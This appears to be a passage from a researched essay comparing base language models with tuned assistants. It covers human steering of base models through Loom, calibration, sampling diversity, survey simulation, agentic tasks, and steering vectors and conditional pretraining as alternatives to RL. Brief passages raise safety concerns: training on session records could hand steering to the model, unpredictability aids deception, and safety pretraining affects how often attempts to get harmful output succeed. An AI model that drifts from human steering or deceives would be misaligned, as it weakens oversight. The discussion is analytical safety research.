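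The count also leaves out failed searches. Suppose someone finds a good text after two choices, reads a hundred alternatives looking for something better, and goes back to the first version. The finished path shows 4 bits of selection, even though the person also chose the text over those hundred alternatives. A reader of some early Loom stories raised this objection, comparing it to a scientist who runs twenty tests and reports only the one that worked. The low figure is a fair measure of how easily the model produced the text, but it is misleading about how typical the text is, which someone impressed by a demonstration needs to know.

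The measure can also overstate a person's control. Choosing among four continuations that make the same point in similar words still counts as 2 bits, but the choice hardly matters. Tuned models often produce such similar continuations. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, the independent writer Gwern describes a severe loss of diversity that follows tuning on human preferences. This loss is probably the best practical reason to use Loom with a base model.

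### Testimony and experiments

Nearly all the evidence that cyborgism works is testimony, much of it from janus, who used GPT-3 intensively for about six months. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was still too weak, but had helped indirectly by teaching janus how such models behave. This admission is some evidence of janus's honesty, but the benefit was modest for the founding example of a research strategy.

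GPT-4's base version impressed janus much more than those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which had produced a lot of nonsense on technical subjects. Often all four of its continuations were correct and insightful, and janus chose between them mainly by the direction they took. Given a description of language models and a sample of janus's style, it reproduced the main ideas of an essay janus had written about language models. janus judged it definitely useful for early-stage alignment work, where researchers are still looking for the right concepts, and thought that having it in 2020 instead of GPT-3 would have put the work much further ahead.

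GPT-4 base was also harder to handle. When a prompt contained a contradiction, the older models could continue it as surreal fiction, but an unexplained flaw tended to derail GPT-4 base's text. Sometimes the continuation included a complaint about the preceding gibberish, and then the document ended. A mediocre opening produced dull text that was hard to improve by selection alone. This might help explain why GPT-4 base scored below Mixtral with a fixed prompt in Zhao and colleagues' tests, though nobody has checked.

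These impressions come from only two long, open-ended sessions, and janus could not yet publish the outputs for other people to judge. Moreover, someone who picks the most interesting of four passages twenty times will end up with an interesting text, whether or not its ideas are sound. The earlier formula for imperfect checkers also applies to people. If one passage in five contains a sound idea, and a reader keeps all of those and 30% of the rest, only 45% of the kept passages contain a sound idea.

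There seems to be no controlled study of Loom or of research done by steering a base model. The closest experiment concerns short essays. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the original GPT-3 base model and one with text-davinci-003, a tuned version. Pressing a key brought up five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

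| | Alone | With base model | With tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per essay | — | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Share of requests that led to an accepted suggestion | — | 71% | 70% |
| Share of text written by the model | — | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity between essays on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |

The writers accepted suggestions from the two models about equally often, which suggests they found them about equally useful. The last row shows how much the essays' main points overlap. Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than the others, while those written with the base model were not significantly more alike than those written alone. This supports what Kees and janus say about narrowing. It also shows that a base model needs no elaborate prompt when the task is to continue somebody's text. But the study provides little evidence about the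 quality of the essays, and writing 300 words of opinion is much easier than research. Both models are also several generations old.

In a larger experiment, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025, *Partnering with Generative AI*) randomly assigned 486 people to different ways of developing ideas with a language model. When the model rewrote people's ideas, quality rose substantially, but the ideas became less diverse and people felt less ownership of them. When the model only asked questions or made suggestions, quality still rose, and diversity and ownership held up. This supports letting the human lead, but it doesn't favour base models in particular, since tuned assistants are good at asking useful questions about someone's idea.

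### What became of the practice

The tools are easier to get now than in 2023, but few people seem to use them. celeste's *Loom* (2023), a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, has had 59 releases and 6,302 downloads, including nine downloads in the most recent week on record. Some of the downloads are probably existing users updating. Newer tools such as deepfates's *textile* offer the same branching tree for language models in general. Much of the discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Cyborgism* page, which collects posts on the subject, is still a stub.

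Kees's next tool relied less on base models. *Pantheon Interface* (Kees and Vanhanen, 2024) describes a program in which a user types a stream of thoughts and several AI characters comment on them. Kees and Vanhanen first wrote prompts that gave base models useful personalities, and some of these worked well in isolation. But the characters always ended up producing nonsense once the prompt included the user's own text, which looked nothing like the rest of it. So chat models now play the characters, and a base model only predicts the user's next thought, which Kees and Vanhanen say is far from the best use of a base model. Their account is useful to compare with janus's because they were sympathetic to base models and tried hard to make them work for users without special skills.

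The AI Safety Camp team combined the two kinds of model, exploring ideas with code-davinci-002 and then refining them with the tuned GPT-4. They thought fiction suited a base model better than science, because a story can take a strange turn and still work, while one false claim in a paper makes further bad claims more likely. Branching has since spread to tools built around assistants. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answer to an open question into a series of decisions, which the user can see and change. The user still steers, but through a handful of explicit decisions rather than every hundred tokens. In a study with 15 participants working on philosophy, poetry and labelling data for AI alignment, people substantively revised what they had made with a more ordinary interface.

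The community around janus, which calls itself "the borgs", now mostly studies the models themselves. Cube Flipper, a consciousness researcher, visited the non-profit Anima Labs and wrote *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) with its members, including janus. They discuss whether models can observe their own internal states, and much of their interest is in Claude 3 Opus, a tuned Anthropic model that the community campaigned to keep available. Critics accuse the group of confirmation bias because it gives weight to what models say about themselves. In more conventional work, Anima reports finding a similar internal representation of emotion in four families of open models, including in base models before any post-training. This work differs from the faster alignment research that Kees and janus hoped for, although they did expect long experience with base models to teach people how the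 models behave.

### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that the person is too slow. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern applies Amdahl's law, under which the slowest unavoidable step limits the speed of a whole process. If a person's share of the time is $s$, even an infinitely fast model can speed up the work by a factor of at most $1/s$. In the 2,000-token example, the person has to read 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, which takes 25 minutes at 240 words a minute. Generating them takes about one minute at 140 tokens a second, so a faster model would save almost no time. The person gets 1,500 finished words in about 26 minutes, roughly the pace of a good typist working without pauses. Agents don't have this limit, because a company can run thousands at once.

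Kees and janus would answer that they cared less about speed than about helping people have thoughts they could not have had alone, a few of which might be worth more than any number of routine results. This reply is coherent, and it suits early conceptual work better than engineering, but no published result so far clearly shows people having such thoughts. Gwern accepts that the person is a bottleneck and proposes a different remedy, which is to train a model continually on one user's writing and corrections so that the user is needed only for hard cases. Gwern also thinks that tuned models have become less repetitive since 2023 and can now write creatively if the prompt makes them work harder. If so, base models are losing some of their advantage in variety.

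People also doubt that the human is really steering. One early commenter argued that we don't know how to tell whether a person keeps control of a system they have become part of. Kees and janus's side replied that the point of the project was to answer this question. If sampling settles 3 bits per token, it settles about 6,000 bits over 2,000 tokens, while the person's choices settle 40. But most of those 6,000 bits decide between near-synonyms, whereas the person's 40 can decide which claim the text makes. A predictor also has no goal to pursue from one passage to the next, so its influence should be closer to drift than to a plan.

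A writer can still drift far from the original plan. janus admitted that a text written with GPT-4 base had strayed well off its intended course, mostly because the model produced lines too good to cut. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar effect in a study of 1,291 writing sessions and 19 interviews. Suggestions that appeared as people typed interrupted their thinking, and they began deciding whether they agreed with the model instead of coming up with ideas. The researchers had deliberately given that model strong opinions, so a base model might have a weaker effect. In Padmakumar and He's essays, though, about 40% of the main points typically came from the model, whether it was base or tuned.

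Loom creates a more specific problem for anyone who, like Hubinger and colleagues, wants a model to predict only humans. janus found that texts written in Loom tended to start referring to themselves and to Loom, although nobody had mentioned either. Strange, carefully selected text is evidence that its author is not an ordinary human, and a good predictor will use that evidence. As a session continues, the model may increasingly predict what an AI would write. The user can cut passages that openly indicate an AI author, but the implied author may also change in ways that are harder to notice.

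Better tools for alignment researchers could also help people who are making AI more capable. Kees and janus considered this the weakest point of their plan. They noted that alignment research was wordier and more philosophical than capabilities research, so a tool for thinking in prose might help it more. They also suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup, and keeping the most powerful tools secret. They conceded that the better these barriers work, the less the tools are likely to speed up anyone's research. Kees and Vanhanen later published Pantheon's code after judging the risks to be fairly small, and capabilities researchers turned to coding agents. Little harm seems to have resulted, but this does little to vindicate the plan, since the tools were probably harmless because they weren't very powerful.

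Session records pose a different risk, because a large enough collection could teach a model to do the steering itself. Each time someone chooses one continuation and rejects three, Loom stores three pairs of a better and a worse text, so the 20 choices in the example yield 60 pairs. Developers use this kind of data for DPO or to train a reward model. Kees and janus saw the temptation to hand over some of the steering and compared it to adding a guidance computer to a missile. Handing over even a little of the aiming makes the weapon much more useful, but at some point it is no longer just a tool. They recommended constant vigilance, but their own list of ideas included custom models trained on interaction data. Gwern recommends training on a user's corrections. Someone who wants to stay with an untuned model can choose not to train on the records, but has less control over what others do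 with them. Padmakumar and He, for instance, released their essays together with every suggestion the models had made.

Finally, long sessions may harm the people who do them. An early user described losing the sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, which left them open to being hurt by what the characters said. The user also warned about lost sleep, and that a model will continue a despairing train of thought for as long as someone feeds it one. janus agreed that the work was psychologically difficult and that people could use it to escape the real world. But janus thought that seeing four continuations side by side gave some protection because it showed how arbitrary each one was, whereas a chat window presents a single voice that is easy to mistake for a person. This is plausible, though it again rests on one user's experience. janus also advised that only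 psychologically healthy and resilient people should take up cyborgism, but people have to judge for themselves whether they qualify.

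## Comparing base models with tuned assistants by kind of work

Loom makes up for a base model's weaknesses with a person's time, and a tuned assistant needs much less of that time. The case for using a base model therefore depends on how well its tuned version would do the same job. The tuned version usually does better. The exceptions are mostly jobs that need varied outputs or an accurate probability.

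### A fair test

The cold-store manager, choosing between a base model and an assistant for the incident summaries, can measure the effect of tuning by comparing two models built on the same pretrained weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its base version. Comparing an older base model with the newest assistant mixes the effect of tuning with months of other progress, although it is the right comparison for deciding which model to use today.

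The manager should write a separate prompt for each model and spend the same time improving each one, practising on reports that don't appear in the test. The base model needs a document with examples and the assistant needs an instruction, and each might do badly with the other's prompt.

Published comparisons often fall short of this. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a base model only the opening of a story but gave its tuned versions an instruction in a chat template. They note that the difference between the base model and the first tuned version therefore reflects both the tuning and the change in prompt.

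The two models should also get the same computing budget, counting rejected samples, the examples in the base model's prompt and any reasoning the assistant writes before it answers. This can change the result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model was right in 56% of attempts and its reasoning version in 93%. That works out at about 1.8 attempts per correct answer for the base model and 1.1 for the tuned one. If the tuned model's attempts are more than 1.7 times as long, which is likely for a model trained to reason at length, the base model uses less compute per correct answer. This assumes that checking answers takes no compute or human effort.

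### The cost of an accepted result

Most users care about what they pay for each result they can accept:

$$\text{cost per accepted result} = \frac{\text{cost per try} + \text{cost of checking}}{\text{success rate}}$$

The figures below are illustrative. The success rates are those of the two imaginary models in the earlier pass@k example, and each check costs $2, which is four minutes' pay at $30 an hour.

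| | Base model | Tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per try | $0.02 | $0.05 |
| Success rate | 5% | 72% |
| Cost per accepted result, $2 human check | about $40 | about $2.85 |
| Cost per accepted result, free automatic check | $0.40 | $0.07 |

When a person checks the outputs, the price of the model hardly matters. Even a free base model would cost $40 per accepted result, because someone has to read twenty outputs to find a good one. If checking is free, the base model costs only 33 cents more per result than the assistant, and a user who avoids tuning for safety reasons might be willing to pay that.

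The formula is exact only if the check never makes a mistake, and it leaves out the cost of writing and testing prompts. If that takes $100 of someone's time, it adds 10 cents to each of a thousand results but $10 to each of ten. The formula also doesn't account for differences between problems, which can make it cheapest to use both models. In the earlier example, the tuned model succeeded 90% of the time on 80% of the problems and never on the other 20%. Someone who needed every problem solved could try the tuned model three times, for about $6, and then switch to the base model. After three failures, the problem is almost certainly one that the tuned model can't solve, and the base model would solve it for about $40.

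### Random choices

Some jobs need outputs in particular proportions, such as test data in which 70% of customers pay on time. Researchers usually score these jobs by total variation distance, which compares the probabilities $P_i$ that the user wanted with the frequencies $Q_i$ that the model produced:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the user wants 70% A and 30% B but the model always answers A, the distance is 0.3.

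Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave base and tuned models five such targets, including a fair coin and an uneven choice among five options. They called each model 200 times per target. These are the average distances:

| Model family | Base | Tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
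| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

(The increases come from unrounded figures.) The base models did better, but all three missed both uneven five-way targets by more than 0.20, the threshold Jang and colleagues use for failure. The tuned Llama model also beat its base version on the 70/30 target, by 0.02 to 0.15.

In the OLMo 2 family, the damage grew with each stage of post-training. The average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RL. RL added the least, but it came last, when there was less left to damage. A Qwen model with continued pretraining on code sampled as well as the original base model, so extra training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

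The same thing happens in a larger model. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10, one at a time. The base model's answers were spread much more evenly than those of its four tuned versions, which consistently favoured 7.

For many uses, a tuned model can avoid the problem by outputting the probabilities and leaving the random draws to ordinary software. GPT-4o, a tuned model, missed similar targets by 0.52 on average when it had to produce one sample per call, but by 0.03 when it had to output the probabilities. A base model has a practical advantage only when nobody can list the options in advance, or when the model has to choose unpredictably by itself.

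West and Potts tested the second case with games. They had Llama 3.1 models play rock paper scissors against an opponent that could see the probability of each move and played whatever beat the most likely one. At 70 billion parameters, the base model's wins minus losses came to −15% of rounds, compared with −50% for Meta's tuned version and −21% for a version with supervised tuning only. A perfectly random player would break even. The tuned models tended to become more predictable after a win or a tie. In a hiding game against a similar opponent, the base model scored +51 and Meta's tuned version scored −38. Perfect play would score about +71.

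These opponents are much better informed than any real one, so the games measure predictability more than skill. West and Potts also note that unpredictability is useful for deception, so losing it may be good for safety.

### Varied prose

West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest between the 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned versions. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and paid readers compared them in pairs. On every topic, readers judged one of the base model's poems the most original. But its poems never won for pleasantness, won for overall preference on only one topic, and had the lowest median rank for preference. So a base model is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a strange, striking line, but only if they are willing to discard many bad ones.

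Stories show the same trade-off on a larger scale. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 stories for each prompt and estimated how many were really different. The estimate was 6.9 for the Olmo 3 base model and about 2.6 for its tuned versions. But when another language model judged the stories in pairs, the tuned versions beat the base model more than 97% of the time. The judge may be biased toward polished prose, as in the tests of URIAL, but that bias is unlikely to explain all of such a wide margin.

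RL alone did little to reduce variety in this experiment. Models trained with RL directly after pretraining, with no instruction tuning, kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories and won about half of their comparisons with it. The largest loss of variety, averaged over 15 tasks, came when the reasoning version was trained on examples written by just two other models, a step that removed 62% of the base model's variety.

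To study variation within stories, Li and colleagues cut off human stories partway through and had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them at four stages of training. They measured how unevenly each story moved by comparing the jumps in meaning from one sentence to the next. Writers of *New Yorker* fiction, for example, stay on one subject for a while and then leap to another. The base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones, and those written after the last stage of tuning were 22% less uneven. Surprise and conflict also gave way to neutral sentences. The unevenness measure doesn't show whether the continuations were any good.

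In Padmakumar and He's study, only the tuned model made writers' essays significantly more alike. Together with the results above, this is fairly strong evidence that tuning narrows the range of what a model writes. It doesn't show that people prefer the wider range. A base model is most useful here when a person chooses among its outputs, and the main resource this takes is the person's time.

### Calibration

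A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration can save a lot of checking. If the cold-store manager knows that answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time, the manager may decide to check only the less confident ones.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. Software sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

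$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A bin with 90% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. On average, the base models answered 68.1% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 6.2 points. The tuned versions, in their usual chat format, answered 72.9% correctly, with an error of 22.0 points. The increase in calibration error ranged from about 5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to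 36 for the smallest Gemma 3.

The user has to get the model's confidence from probabilities or repeated samples. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models state a percentage for each possible answer, the base models' average error rose to 39 points and the tuned models' to 61. Presenting the tuned model's answer as if the user had suggested it helped, because the models assigned more confidence to their own answers than to identical ones attributed to someone else.

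The pretraining loss itself gives base models a reason to be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain it roughly like this. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, and there is only one alternative. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

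If it lowered the probability to 60%, its loss would fall to about 0.673. Pretraining should produce easy improvements like this one, provided the model can tell how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. RL gives no such incentive. When only correct answers earn a reward, a model does best by always giving its most likely answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The tuned models were often overconfident.

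The advantage disappeared when base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. The models became underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. The theory predicts this failure, since a model that needs to reason can't determine its final answer in advance. Users would also most like to know how far to trust the model on these problems.

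It is less clear whether supervised tuning alone harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that in one Mistral family, a model with only instruction tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while DPO made calibration much worse. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made several models overconfident on MMLU. It also reports that label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than 100% probability for each correct token, reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

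The problem may also come partly from what developers choose to reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. If rewards are part of the cause, developers could tune assistants to be better calibrated, and base models would lose some of this advantage.

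### Simulating survey respondents

Social scientists and market researchers sometimes use language models in place of people. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether this works. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest that those studies were measuring two different abilities. A model can emulate, by answering many times as an individual respondent, or estimate, by stating what percentage of people would choose each option.

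They tested three pairs of models on 59 questions about economics from a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, for the public as a whole and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, the models answered in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the survey's options. These are the average total variation distances from the real answers:

| Model | Emulating, base | Emulating, tuned | Estimating, base | Estimating, tuned |
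|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at emulating, and two of the three tuned models were better at estimating. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the tuned models' replies shared far more wording with one another than the base models' replies did. Grief-Albert and colleagues connect this with Marks and colleagues' idea that a tuned model plays one character, the Assistant. A tuned model that answers as a Republican would then be the Assistant doing an impression of a Republican. This fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that tuned models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. But they accept that tuning may simply make outputs less varied, with no character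 involved.

The emulating base models did hardly better than a guess that every option is equally popular, which has an average distance of 0.271. They did better on a second measure, which gives credit for landing on a neighbouring option, such as "somewhat" instead of "very". Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger tuned model, got within 0.142 by estimating the percentages. A strong assistant is the better choice for someone who only wants the percentages. A base model makes sense when the work needs the respondents' own words, for example to try out an interview guide.

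A larger test, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), used 20 datasets of human choices and opinions. It scored models from 0, for guessing that people split equally among the options, to 100, for a perfect match. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and the best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Across 13 matched pairs, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. On questions with two options, tuning went from helping to hurting when the split was more even than roughly 76% to 24%. But Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities and had the tuned models state percentages. Each method suited its model, but the overall scores mostly show how well tuned models estimate percentages and are weak evidence of how well they can play individual people.

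### Knowledge, mathematics and code

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of five model families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on their knowledge of population statistics. In all five, the tuned version did as well as the base model or better. The test used official US data on subjects such as health, income and drug use. In one version, the prompt was a question such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" served as the model's estimate. That format should suit a base model, since one might expect a good predictor of text to know how common things are.

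The main text reports only that tuning made no substantial difference and worsened the results on a few tasks. All the models did badly. A forecaster who knew only the overall average for each question, and nothing about how groups differ, would have scored 46 out of 100 on a selection of the harder tasks, and no model clearly beat that. For statistics like these, looking up the survey is better than using either kind of model.

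Tuning also makes only a modest difference on ordinary factual questions. It added about five points on MMLU in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base version recalled short facts nearly as well as its tuned version. The tuned model's accuracy makes it the better choice for a user who draws one answer and can't check it. But a base model may be better for someone who would rather leave hard questions unanswered, because its confidence more reliably shows which questions are hard.

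In mathematics, how useful a base model is compared with a tuned one depends on whether there is a checker, as the pass@k results suggested. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found at least one correct answer among 16 samples for 94 to 97% of the problems with both base and tuned models, but the tuned models were right more often per attempt. School mathematics is therefore among the best cases for a base model when a strict automatic checker is available. Without a checker, a model that is right 93% of the time is much more useful than one that is right 56% of the time.

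Programmers can often check code by running tests, so code should be another good case for untuned models. Power sampling did well on short programs, but there is little other evidence on untuned models. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from reasoning before it answered, its scores fell by 32% on HumanEval and 20% on MBPP, both sets of short programming problems. Much of its success therefore comes from reasoning first, a habit that tuning had strengthened. On MBPP, they also estimate that only 38% of the variety lost in tuning was variety among correct programs. The rest was lost because the tuned model wrote fewer wrong programs.

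Writing short programs is a small part of what programmers do. Ordinary software work involves reading a large codebase, changing several files and running the result, so it is more relevant to compare how the models perform as agents.

### Long tasks with tools

A long task magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task with probability

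$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

At 95% per step, the chance of finishing is only 0.6%. A four-point gap would hardly matter in a single answer, but here it makes one model about sixty times as likely to finish as the other.

More samples help much less here than with short problems. The weaker model would need about 170 complete runs for one success. If software could check every step and have the model redo the bad ones, the model would need only about 105 steps in total. But few real tasks have a reliable check at every step, and if a person does the checking, they are again working as in Loom.

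The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because a good agent notices and corrects many of its mistakes. In practice, this probably widens the gap between assistants and base models, because developers train assistants on tasks where recovering from a mistake earns a reward. A base model only predicts how the record of the work would continue, and a record with several blunders is likely to continue with more.

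Tuned models have become very good at long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the time horizon of the leading models has risen from about one hour in March 2025 to many hours, based mostly on software tasks.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a base model running as an agent on tasks like METR's, so there is no comparable figure for an untuned model. Such a test could use a prompt written as a log of a programmer's terminal, with a few finished sessions as examples. Software would stop the model after each command it predicted, before it made up the output, then run the command and paste in the real output. Mid-training for some base models, such as ZGCM-1, included records of agents at work. The prompt would have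 to fit within the model's context limit, which rules out Trinity-Large-TrueBase for long tasks.

Without such a test, nobody can say how large the gap is. It is very unlikely to be small, because base models drift after a single follow-up question, and a day's work for an agent can involve hundreds of exchanges with its tools. Nor can anyone say how much of the tuned models' success depends on RL in particular, since developers also train agents on recorded examples.

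### Which model for which work

| Kind of work | Better choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws in stated proportions | Base model, unless ordinary software can make the draws | Good; four model families, one of them also tested at 70 billion parameters |
| Original or varied drafts for a person to choose from | Base model | Fairly strong on variety; weak on whether people prefer the results |
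| One finished story or poem | Tuned assistant | Moderate; it rests on one AI judge and one small contest |
| Knowing how far to trust a short answer | Base model | Strong, across many models and several sets of questions |
| Replies in the words of survey respondents | Base model | Moderate; three pairs of models and one survey |
| Percentages for a population | Strong tuned assistant, or the survey itself | Moderate; the tests drew out answers in different ways |
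| Short factual answers | Tuned assistant, by a little | Strong |
| Mathematics with a free, strict checker | Either, depending on the cost per try | Moderate; mostly small models and familiar problems |
| Short programs with tests | Probably the tuned assistant | Weak; few tests of untuned models |
| Anything a person must check output by output | Tuned assistant, unless variety is the point | Strong where success rates differ widely |
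| Long tasks with tools | Tuned assistant | Strong for what tuned models can do; no direct test of base models |

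## Tuning without reinforcement learning

Most of the tuned assistants in these comparisons had been through instruction tuning, preference training and RL, so their lead over base models doesn't show how much RL itself contributes. Someone who gives up only RL can still use other methods, which can close nearly the whole gap on mathematics tests. But the largest gains come from training a model to imitate another model that has had RL. The remaining methods change the model less and produce smaller gains.

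### Steering a model's internal activity

Prompting requires no tuning. The next smallest change is to alter the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Activations are the numbers the network uses at each layer to represent the text so far. A steering vector is a list of numbers of the same length, which software adds to the activations at one layer to make some kind of behaviour more likely.

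Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to find out what reasoning models have that their base models lack. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected a reasoning model's solutions and trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds according to the activations behind them. Checking an intermediate result is one kind of step they had in mind.
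2. For each kind, they trained a vector to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagreed.
3. On a new problem, they ran both models side by side. Where the models agreed on the next token, the software output it. Where they disagreed, the software worked out which kind of step the reasoning model was taking, added the matching vector to the base model, and let the base model choose the token.

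In four pairs where the reasoning model was trained only with RL, the steered base model closed an average of 76% of the gap in accuracy on three mathematics tests. The software steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. With Qwen2.5-32B, steering raised accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K and from 61.1% to 81.8% on the harder MATH500, compared with 97.2% and 95.8% for the RL-trained version. In the five pairs where the reasoning model was trained on worked solutions, steering closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while training on worked solutions teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the 11% figure might instead come from a weakness in how they trained the steering vectors.

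The result fits the pass@k evidence, but the method still depends on RL, because an RL-trained model has to run alongside the base model to determine when and how the software intervenes. Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering can't pass on the answers, but sparsity alone doesn't rule this out. If the software steers 50 tokens of a 500-token solution and picks one of 15 vectors each time, its choices can carry up to 50 × log₂ 15, or about 195 bits, and specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. Still, it is hard to see how vectors for general habits like checking would encode a particular number.

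Finding useful vectors without a reasoning model may be difficult. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes vectors computed from a base model's activations that made the reasoning model backtrack, or abandon one line of thought for another, but did not have this effect on the base model itself. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors may have worked because they were trained to have an effect. Training a vector doesn't avoid RL, however, if the training itself uses RL. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of reasoning induced by RL, reports that a trained vector at a single layer often recovers a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

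Steering leaves the original predictor intact, and anyone can switch the steering off. But while it is on, the output is no longer the model's prediction of how some text continues. It may be that no prompt would produce the same activations, so the argument that a user is only conditioning a predictor doesn't clearly apply.

### Labelling the pretraining text

A developer who is willing to pretrain a new model can steer it by labeling its training data. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer, such as a classifier for offensive comments, to rate every sentence or line of the training text. They put a "good" marker before segments that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained on all of it with the ordinary next-token loss. When they used the model, they started the prompt with the "good"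 marker.

In a model with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the markers only in a later phase of training was much less effective. The alternatives tested included two RL methods for fixed data. No alternative did better on both unwanted output and general ability in any of the three tasks.

This is conditioning in the strict sense, because the marker is part of the text and the model's objective is still prediction. By Bayes' rule,

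$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

But "good" means only that the classifier passed the text, so the model predicts text that would pass, including offensive text that the classifier misses.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a warning tag through harmful documents, and during generation they discarded any candidate text that made the tag a likely next token. They also rewrote harmful pages to explain the dangers and added dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests. With all these measures together, attempts to get harmful output succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%.

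The best time to introduce these safety measures depends on how people will use the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares introducing the same measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. The base model was safest under ordinary sampling when the measures began at 20% or 60%, but with the software that watches for the tag, it was safest when they began at the start of pretraining. A model that saw only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which supports labelling bad text rather than removing it.

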